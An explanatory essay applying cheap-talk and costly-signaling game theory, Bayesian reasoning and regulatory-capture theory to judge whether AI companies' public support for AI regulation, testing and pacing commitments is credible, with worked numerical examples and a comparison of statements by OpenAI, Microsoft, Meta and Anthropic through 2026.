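# How to tell whether an AI company's support for taxes, regulation or safety rules is credible

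## How costly signals and binding commitments differ from cheap talk

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, take public positions on how governments should tax and regulate AI. AI developers ask for taxes, regulation and safety rules that would bind them. They also lobby legislators, fund political groups and sometimes revise earlier promises. Legislators, journalists, employees and voters therefore have to decide how much to believe them. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to job applicants and governments.

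A company can say it supports a rule whether or not it wants that rule. Suppose one company wants a law that requires safety tests before a new model's release, while a second would rather see the law fail but likes the goodwill that comes from seeming to support it. Both can publish the same statement, and an observer who has only that statement cannot tell them apart. A company's stated position is what it publicly claims to support or oppose, while its revealed position is what its lobbying, spending and conduct on actual bills show that it supports or opposes. A company is sincere if it wants the rule it asks for, and insincere if it would rather not have it.

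### What costless words can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds no one and cannot be verified directly. It is only sometimes worthless. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that matters to both of them.

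Suppose the sender is an AI company and the receiver is a legislature. The company knows θ, how light a rule could safely be, on a scale from 0 (only the strictest rule is safe) to 1 (no rule is needed). The legislature initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and it wants to choose a lightness, *a*, that matches θ. The company wants the rule to be lighter than θ by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal, so the legislature's payoff is −(θ − *a*)² and the company's is −(θ + *b* − *a*)². *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a game theory course at MIT, works through this uniform-quadratic case in detail.

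Exact honesty cannot last here. If the legislature took every number at face value, the company would add *b* to the truth. If the legislature then subtracted *b*, the company would add 2*b*. Vague messages can survive, though. Suppose only two messages carry meaning, "low" and "high", for values below and above some cutoff θ₁. The legislature responds to each with the middle of its range, θ₁/2 or (1 + θ₁)/2. A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two responses, so its ideal has to lie halfway between them:

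θ₁ + *b* = (1 + 2θ₁)/4, which gives θ₁ = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.4, and the legislature sets the rule at 0.2 if the company says "low" and 0.7 if it says "high". A company whose true value is 0.3 would like the rule set at 0.35. It says "low" because saying "high" would move the rule to 0.7, much further than it wants. As the bias grows, the "low" range shrinks, and it vanishes at *b* = 1/4. At or above that bias, the company would say "high" whatever its true value, so the legislature learns nothing. Smaller biases allow more precise messages. At 0.05, the company can use three ranges, with cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15, but not four.

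Crawford and Sobel proved for a wider class of preferences that in equilibrium (when neither side gains by changing its behavior alone), a message reveals only which range the true state falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and corrected them in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem still holds.

On many public questions, a company's bias is larger than a quarter of the scale. Almost any company would like listeners to believe it favors sensible regulation. Wolitzky's notes also cover this case. If the sender wants the listener to choose the same one of two actions whatever the facts, the sender's message conveys no information in any equilibrium.

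Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a hiring example to show when talk is informative. Sally knows her own ability, but her employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people are miserable in it, Sally tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if, and only if, it is true. "We support AI safety" is not self-signaling, because a company would want people to believe it even if it were false. "Our new model cannot run on your hospital's computers" usually is, since a vendor gains little from a botched installation.

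They also warn against treating all talk as noise. People who share a language start from a statement's literal meaning and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, even though cheap-talk models always have an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores everything. People also seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so an unbacked statement may deserve slightly more weight than the models give it.

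A sender whose general praise is not credible can still convey information by comparing options. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants only to make a sale, and knows the value of each to the buyer. The seller cannot credibly praise both goods but can credibly say which is better, and in the worked example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. By the same reasoning, an observer may learn more by asking a company which of two bills it prefers than by asking whether it supports regulation. However, the result requires a seller who does not care which good the buyer takes, and Wolitzky doubts that it would hold if the seller had a small private preference between them. An AI company will often have such a preference between bills.

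### When a cost separates the sincere from the insincere

When words aren't credible, an action may be, but only if it is harder for a sender whose claim is false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic statement of this condition. In its example, half the workers produce 1 unit for an employer and the other half produce 2, and the employer can't tell which are which. Reaching education level *y* takes money and effort worth *y* for a less productive worker, but only *y*/2 for a more productive one. The education doesn't change how much either kind of worker produces.

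Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* costs a less productive worker *y*\* and a more productive worker half that. The less productive worker skips the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive worker gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. In what economists call a separating outcome, the two types then act differently, so the employer can tell them apart. If education cost both types the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

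In a pooling outcome, both types do the same thing. If the employer assumes that anyone with less than a small amount of education, say a level of 0.4, is the less productive type, all the workers in this example will get that much. They then all earn the average wage of 1.5, and the employer can't use their education to tell them apart. AI developers could likewise all publish safety policies because lacking one would look bad. An observer would then learn nothing from finding a policy, though a missing one would still be informative.

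What an act reveals also depends on what observers already expect. With Spence's numbers, *y*\* = 1.5 can lead to the separating outcome just described, or to one in which nobody gets any education. In the second case, the employer assumes that people without education are average, so the extra wage for getting it is too small to be worthwhile. A costlier signal also doesn't necessarily reveal more. Raising *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 uses up more of the able workers' resources but improves the sorting, in Spence's words, "not one bit".

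A costly signal is an action that a sincere company would find worth taking and an insincere one would not. The size of an expense alone does not make it a costly signal.

### A $20 million gift

Suppose any company that is believed gains goodwill from customers, staff and officials worth $30 million. Suppose also that giving $20 million to a group that campaigns for a rule raises the rule's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The rule would cost an insincere company $1 billion, but a sincere company would lose nothing on balance, because it values the result as much as the money it gives up.

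The sincere company pays 20 to gain 30, so it gives. The insincere company also pays 20, but giving raises its chance of losing 1,000 by 2 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 20. Its total expected cost of 40 exceeds the gain of 30, so it keeps its money. The table compares these two cases with two others in which the signal fails.

| Company and gift ($ millions) | Price of gift | Expected cost of rule | Total cost | Gain from being believed | Does it give? |
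|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere; rule costs it nothing on balance | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Insincere; rule costs it 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 | No |
| Insincere; gift has no effect on the rule | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Indifferent to safety; rule earns it 500 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | Yes |

The $20 million gift separates the sincere company from the insincere one because it makes the rule more likely, and the rule would hurt only the insincere one. The expense alone would not separate them, since being believed is worth $30 million to each. If the money went to a group with no influence, both would give, and a careful observer would learn nothing from it. Spending that doesn't affect the rule's chances can separate the companies only if the sincere one gains more from being believed. For example, if being believed were worth $50 million to the sincere company and $30 million to the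 other, only the sincere one would be willing to publicly burn $40 million.

The result also depends on numbers that outsiders can only estimate. With the other figures held fixed, the insincere company would start to give if the gift moved the rule's chances by less than 1 percentage point, if the rule would cost it less than $500 million, or if being believed were worth more than $40 million. The same donation can therefore be strong evidence of sincerity when the rule would cost the company a lot, but weak evidence when the rule would barely affect it. Real political donations are even harder to interpret, since one payment can serve several purposes.

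The test fails when the giver would profit from the rule. The company in the last row of the table does not care about safety, but the rule would earn it $500 million, perhaps by burdening its competitors. Its expected gain from the rule covers half of the gift. If the rule would earn it more than $1 billion, it would give even if nobody ever heard about it. An observer can still conclude that such a company wants the rule, so in the narrow sense it is sincere, but not that it wants the rule for the public reasons it offers or that the rule is a good one. Spence saw the same limit in his own example, where education may stop working as a signal if it pays well enough in itself that everyone invests heavily in it. An observer therefore has to ask who gains from a rule before interpreting support for it.

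### Sunk costs and tied hands

A second line of work began with threats of war. After 1945 the United States had to persuade others that it would fight for distant allies. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compares this method with the other main one, sinking costs. A government sinks costs when it spends money at the time it signals, for instance by mobilizing troops, and can't recover that money whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty later if, and only if, it backs down. Fearon's example is the "audience cost", the punishment that a leader's own public imposes for a broken commitment.

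In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs in equilibrium whether leaders sink costs or tie their hands, but leaders do better on average by tying their hands. Honest and dishonest companies alike pay a sunk cost, whereas only a company that breaks its promise pays a penalty for breaking it, and a company that plans to do so has to count that penalty from the start. But tying hands creates a greater risk of war in the model than sinking costs does, because a leader who cannot back down may have to fight. A company could likewise bind itself to a safety test that later turns out to be a poor one.

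Those who break a commitment must actually face the penalty, and the evidence from diplomacy is discouraging. Fearon himself noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs in his model does not operate in every real case. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) cites Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. A company that stakes only its reputation on a promise relies on the same kind of penalty, which works only if its customers and staff notice the breach, care about it and act.

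Quek adds two more mechanisms by separating when the sender bears a cost from whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, come later whether or not the sender follows through. Reducible costs come up front, but following through offsets them. For example, a state that has already built bomb shelters would lose less in a war, so its threat to fight is more credible. An AI company does something similar if it builds reporting systems before a bill requiring them passes, because the spending saves money if the bill becomes law and is largely wasted if it doesn't.

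Installment costs deserve some suspicion because they are paid after the announcement. Quek points out that when a government announces that it will build a base, it has not yet spent anything and may never pay in full. Similarly, a company that announces five years of spending on safety research has not yet spent any of that money, so observers need some reason to expect the later payments.

In December 2017, Quek also tested how 1,707 American adults reacted to the four mechanisms. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost, while a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility at the low level too. The experiments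 measured what people believe about an invented country, and a signal can persuade people without being reliable. Still, the results suggest that modest costs may fail to persuade an audience even when they are well chosen.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in an October 2023 policy brief, which includes a case study on how companies develop and release large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The brief lists public commitments to test AI models as an example of tying hands. This classification is generous, because a public commitment ties a company's hands only to the extent that somebody will penalize the company for breaking it. Without that prospect, the commitment is cheap talk. CSET's example of a sunk cost, large investment in facilities for testing AI, is stronger because an outsider can check whether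 the buildings and equipment exist. Even so, the investment counts as a signal only if an insincere company would not have made it for commercial reasons.

### Sincere promises that fail later

A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it when its incentives change. Suppose that in January it pledges to hold back any model that fails an outside safety test. It expects a delay to cost about $10 million, and it values the trust that the pledge brings at $30 million. In November a rival releases a competing model, the company's own model fails the test, and a delay would now cost $200 million. Breaking the pledge would save the company $200 million and lose it $30 million worth of trust, because the pledge included no penalty that rose with the cost of delay. New managers, new investors or a shortage of cash could have had the same effect.

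A company's sincerity (whether it wants the rule) and its reliability (whether it keeps its promise) therefore need separate tests. The $20 million gift is evidence that the company was sincere when it gave the money, but money already spent gives it no reason to support the same rule next year, when the rule may cost it more. A company can also be reliable without being sincere if a contract makes it more expensive to refuse a safety requirement it dislikes. Such a contract is a commitment device, as is a deposit, charter clause or law that makes breaking a promise expensive or impossible. The size of deposit needed depends on how tempting it may become to break the promise, and the January figures would have been a poor guide to that.

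Farrell and Rabin draw a matching distinction for statements about what the speaker intends to do. The listener should ask whether such a statement is self-committing as well as self-signaling. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to follow through. Telling a friend you will meet them at a particular restaurant is both. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two partners does better by slacking whatever the other does, a promise to work hard is neither.

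A promise among competitors may be self-committing but not self-signaling. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by keeping it. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a message should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin thought his argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

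An AI company may say that it would slow down if its rivals did. If it would prefer a shared slowdown to racing ahead alone, saying so could help bring one about, although a rival should still question its motive. If racing ahead is better for the company whatever its rivals do, the statement is worth little without a law or contract that changes the company's incentives. An outsider usually cannot tell from the statement which situation the company is in.

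### How much each piece of evidence should change a belief

In practice an observer rarely knows enough to say that only a sincere company would have acted in a certain way. The useful question is how much more likely a sincere company was to do it than an insincere one. That number is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if insincere).

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. An observer who thinks that one company in four is sincere starts with odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a company then publishes a statement supporting a rule. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would publish it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the probability that the company is sincere rises from 25% to 26%.

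Now the company makes the $20 million gift. If the example's figures were exact, an insincere company would never give, but the observer is unsure of them and thinks that perhaps one insincere company in ten would give as a bluff because it stands to lose less than $500 million from the rule. Some sincere companies will not have $20 million to spare, so suppose that 60% of them give. The ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6. Leaving the statement aside, the odds that the company is sincere rise from 1:3 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. The observer should also count refusals. If the company had declined the chance to give, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the probability would have fallen to about 13%.

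Past conduct works in the same way, with the advantage that a company can no longer change what it did about the last bill, unlike what it says about the next one. Spence distinguished signals, which a sender can alter, from indices, which it cannot, and noted that a person's record can't be altered once it is in the past. The company may still have behaved well for the sake of its reputation. Spence set reputation aside because his job seekers enter the market too seldom to build one, but companies that deal with legislators year after year can.

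Multiplying ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among sincere companies and among insincere ones. Suppose a company endorses a bill, its chief executive writes an article in favor, and it sends the governor a supportive letter. Each alone would have a ratio of 3. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 3 and multiplies all three ratios gets a total of 27, which raises the odds to 9 to 1 and the probability that the company is sincere to 90%. But if one decision in the public affairs office produced all three, the article and the letter would have followed the endorsement whether or not the company was sincere. Given the endorsement, each then has a ratio of about 1, so the correct total is about 3, which makes the odds about even and the probability about 50%.

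To avoid the mistake, the observer takes the evidence in order and asks how likely each new item would be if the company were sincere and if it were not, given what is already known. A letter that repeats an endorsement is expected either way, so it adds little. A company that keeps backing a bill after an amendment doubles its expected cost gives new evidence, because an insincere company would have had good reason to fall silent. The observer also needs a separate estimate of reliability, since the same fact can have different likelihood ratios for sincerity and reliability. A large gift may be strong evidence about whether a company wants a rule today but almost no evidence about whether it will keep a promise three years from now.

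## What AI companies have asked for, and how to make it checkable

A company's statement of support can be tested only if some later event could contradict it. A company that supports "sensible AI regulation" could oppose every bill and still maintain that none of them was sensible, because it has claimed only that an acceptable rule exists somewhere. Support for SB 53, a 2025 California law on AI safety disclosures, can be tested because a campaign to repeal the law would contradict it.

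### A checklist for public statements

To make a statement checkable, an observer copies down the exact words, the date and whether the speaker was speaking for the company. The observer then looks in those words for answers to seven questions:

1. Which bill or provision does the company support? A bill number is the best answer, because the bill's text will answer most of the other questions.
2. Whom would the rule bind: the company, its competitors, or everyone above a certain size?
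3. What threshold brings a company or a model under the rule? It might be revenue, a test score or the computing power that went into training.
4. Who would enforce the rule?
5. What would a company lose by breaking it?
6. When would the rule start, or by when will the company act?
7. What has to happen first? Two common conditions are "if rivals do too" and "only at federal level".

If the speaker gave no answer, the observer leaves the field blank, even if the answer is easy to guess. Finally, the observer writes down an event that would contradict the claim. It is important to do this early, because once there is a bill, both the company and its critics will be tempted to reinterpret the old statement.

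When a company names a specific bill, readers can look up its terms. In a statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic described SB 53 as requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, with an exemption for companies whose annual revenue is below $500 million. Readers can find the other details in the law itself: California's attorney general enforces it, a violation can cost up to $1 million, and it took effect in January 2026.

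A complete set of answers makes it possible to check a company's position against later evidence. The company may still not mean what it says, and the rule it supports may be weak even if it is precise.

### From licenses to waiting periods

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke licenses, and independent auditors would check that developers met safety standards. He named an enforcer and a penalty but was less definite about the threshold. He said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on what a model could do. He did not specify a figure, a bill or a date.

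In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, and Altman called the idea disastrous. This looks like a reversal of his 2023 support for licensing, since a license is a form of prior approval. Altman could answer that in 2023 he had meant only systems far more powerful than any then in use, and that he was now rejecting a much broader scheme. Nobody can settle the question from his 2023 words, because he didn't specify the threshold above which a system would need a license.

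Microsoft also backed licensing in May 2023, proposing a new US agency that would license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Microsoft answered about as many of the seven questions as Altman did. In September 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that Congress should engage with AI to support both innovation and safeguards, which answers none of the questions.

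Anthropic's requests became more demanding during 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating advanced models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The essay gives no figure for the threshold, but Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside it. An observer should check that proposal for the threshold and the penalties before marking either field blank.

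On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan had three steps. Anthropic promised to take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, roughly the access that an employee has. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, partly with government help, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. These steps need separate entries because the first depends only on Anthropic, whereas Anthropic could blame others if the second or third never happened.

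The promise about evaluators was specific enough to check. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with them and noted that a White House accord had since called for similar steps across the industry. An observer can now ask the evaluators what access they have.

Leaders of three other companies endorsed the September essay within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three used these posts to ask for a pause, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. All three posted under their own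 names, so an observer should look for a company document before recording the posts as company policy. Microsoft and Meta were not part of this exchange, but their absence is not evidence of opposition.

The same weekend, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. This is easier to check than "I agree with Dario" because a stock market listing before the end of December would contradict it, whereas it is hard to think of an event that would contradict his agreement with Dario. In a longer reply, which Kanchwala described in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards. A bill could contain these types of rule, but agreeing that standards should exist doesn't specify what they should require.

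In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the common measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass people. It also said that developers should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

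That verdict is too harsh on the yardstick, which is a real quantity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* of them is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. To turn this measure into a limit, a regulator would need a threshold, an agreed set of test texts that developers had not trained on, and some way to relate the score to human ability. Until OpenAI or somebody else supplies these, no model can break the limit. Downes's criticism applies better to the words "evolving" and "sufficient", because whoever interprets them decides what the rule requires.

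In an essay published the same day, Amodei proposed that frontier companies should have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait itself.

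The table sorts these statements by the checklist. A dash marks a field that the words described above leave blank.

| Statement | Rule | Whom it binds | Threshold | Enforcer and penalty | Timing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Licenses, standards, audits | Developers above the threshold | Capability or computing power; no figure | New agency; loss of license | — | — |
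| Microsoft, May 2023 | Licenses | Developers and data centers | Most capable models; no figure | New agency | — | — |
| Meta, September 2023 | "Safeguards" | — | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Outside tests for four risks | Developers of large models | Computing power; no figure in the essay | Government can block a model | — | Protection against arbitrary or political decisions |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (evaluators) | Employee-like access | Anthropic; others if governments require it | Frontier companies | Evaluators report incidents | At once | None for Anthropic |
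| Anthropic, September 2026 (coordination) | Common standards, limits on pace | Frontier companies in democracies | — | — | — | Rivals' agreement, government help, US lead over China |
| Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Agreement with Amodei | — | — | — | — | Hassabis: details to be worked out |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Evaluations, shared standards | — | — | Independent auditors | — | — |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Limits relative to people | — | Perplexity suggested; no figure | — | Limits "evolve" | — |
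| Anthropic, November 2026 (law) | Wait before a new model helps build others | Frontier companies | "Significantly greater" capabilities | Qualified agency; power to block models | 60–90 days at first | — |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (own pledge) | The same wait | Anthropic | Models that advance the frontier | Anthropic itself | 14 days | "As an experiment" |

Anthropic's entries have become more specific since June. OpenAI's have not clearly become more specific since 2023. Altman at least named an agency and a penalty that year, though the yardstick OpenAI now suggests is more exact than anything he offered then.

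### What a number lets outsiders do

Within two days of Amodei's November essay, outsiders had calculated how long his waiting period would delay superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

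Lifland (2026) reached similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project itself. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, but stressed that the figures are highly uncertain. The two analyses share a model, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The agency could also extend the wait, and Amodei proposed the wait alongside mandatory testing and a government power to block models. Still, readers could compare the proposal with its stated purpose, which they can't do with "evolving limits".

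The 14-day pledge drew more scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) judged it hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, even if each one delayed progress by the full 14 days. Lifland called the pledge non-negligible, partly because it would give a company practice. Both could judge the pledge because Anthropic had published the 14-day figure.

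A number is less useful if outsiders can't see what it measures. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called such a delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thought this estimate somewhat too low. An outsider who never saw the original schedule also can't tell whether the six weeks were a precaution or ordinary lateness, but an evaluator inside the company might. The 14-day wait is similarly hard to check because someone has to decide when training ended and whether a model advances the frontier. If Anthropic makes both decisions privately, it could technically keep the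 pledge without waiting at all.

### How a supporter of regulation can oppose every bill

A few moderate-sounding conditions can exclude most bills from a company's promise of support. Suppose a company says it will support any AI safety bill that is federal, binds all its large competitors, creates no new liability, exempts openly released models and relies on an expert agency. If half of all bills meet each condition, and the conditions are independent, then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, meet all five. The company could oppose the other 31 without contradicting itself. If it also requires the bill to be "workable", and keeps the right to decide what that means, it can oppose any bill and still claim to have kept its promise.

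The condition "only at federal level" is especially convenient when Congress is passing nothing. A company can oppose a state bill because the subject belongs to Congress, then oppose the federal bill because of its details. It may also ask for federal preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject. The observer should then record whether the company wants a federal rule to replace the state rules or would accept their removal alone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's position. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal law, and he now wants a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas". He also says that complying with the law should not shield companies from existing liability. This is clearer than most answers, but until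 Anthropic lists the areas in which states could not go further, the words "primarily" and "most" allow it to support a fairly broad override and remain consistent.

Vagueness about enforcement has a similar effect. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. That is a good reason to ask separately who enforces a rule and what the penalty is. But Karpf's criticism applies more to Anthropic's own pledge than to the law the company proposed. Amodei had already suggested in June that the government should be able to block a model, and he repeated the idea in November.

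An observer can still learn from a conditional statement by waiting for a bill that meets the conditions. If the company then supports the bill, that is modest evidence that it was sincere. If it adds a new condition instead, that is strong evidence that it was not, provided that someone recorded the original conditions.

### When generality and conditions are fair

A company's proposal may be vague because the facts are still unclear. In the June essay, Amodei argued that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have required pointless work while missing the real dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he wrote that a rigid list of requirements written in advance could easily put 95% of the compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little. A law is also harder to revise than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore asked first for transparency,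 and for binding tests only once it thought the risks were clear.

This is a good defense of a blank threshold or an unspecified test, which depend on technical knowledge that may not yet exist, but a weaker one of silence about who should enforce a rule or whom it should bind. Altman could name an agency in 2023 without knowing what GPT-6 would be able to do. The defense also gets weaker with time. A company that is really waiting for evidence can say what evidence it needs and when it expects to have it, and an observer can check back then.

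A company can just as legitimately make its support depend on what its rivals do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Even a sincere company might refuse to go first. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule would cost a company $100 million if every rival bore it too, but $400 million if it acted alone and lost customers. The company values the reduction in risk at $200 million if everyone complies and $50 million if it alone complies. It would gain $100 million from a shared rule and lose $350 million by acting alone, so it does best to campaign for a law that binds everyone and not adopt the rule alone.

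A company with the payoffs above could sincerely want the law and still not slow down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, overlooked this when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposals were just a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Such a company could still take smaller steps alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the employees' statement that he would like companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Anthropic's evaluators and its 14-day wait are steps of this kind.

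A law that binds every rival meets the condition "if rivals do too". A company that has cited competition as its reason for not acting alone therefore can't cite it against such a law, unless the competitors it fears are beyond the law's reach. Amodei made that exception for China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If the lead is six months, a rule that delays those companies by four months passes this test, but a nine-month delay doesn't. Observers should record the company's estimate of the lead before a bill appears, because a company that dislikes the bill will be tempted to lower the estimate.

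Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another possible obstacle. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace are legally challenging and will need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies can test whether the law stands in the way of a particular agreement through a US Justice Department procedure, in which they describe the agreement and ask whether the department would currently intend to challenge it. A company that says the law prevents it from coordinating can submit a draft agreement, publish the answer and name the date it will sign if the answer is favorable.

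## When a rule benefits the company that asks for it

A company can lobby hard for a specific bill and still want it for selfish reasons. Economists have long studied why businesses ask for regulation, and critics of Anthropic and OpenAI drew on that work in 2026.

### Why businesses seek regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that applies to them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new firms, measures that weaken substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Control over entry can serve an industry better than money, because money would attract new firms to share it. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its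 creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railroads. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened railroads less) and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks. Because road damage is a public concern, Stigler's evidence doesn't show that private interests alone shaped the limits.

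Regulatory capture is the term economists now use when an industry or its leading firms shape rules to serve their own interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in that article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says the article has lasting value but that Stigler "overclaims" when he describes capture as the norm.

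Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why selfish requests for rules so often succeed. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because the laws removed their competition. Baptists lobbied for the same laws on moral grounds, so legislators could pass a law that enriched bootleggers while talking only about the public good. An AI company can have both motives, since its managers may fear the technology and also expect the rule to hurt their rivals.

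### When a costly rule pays

A rule can raise a company's costs and still increase its profits. Let *c* be what the rule costs the company that supports it, and *g* the profit that the company gains because the rule weakens its rivals. On money alone, the rule pays if

*g* > *c*.

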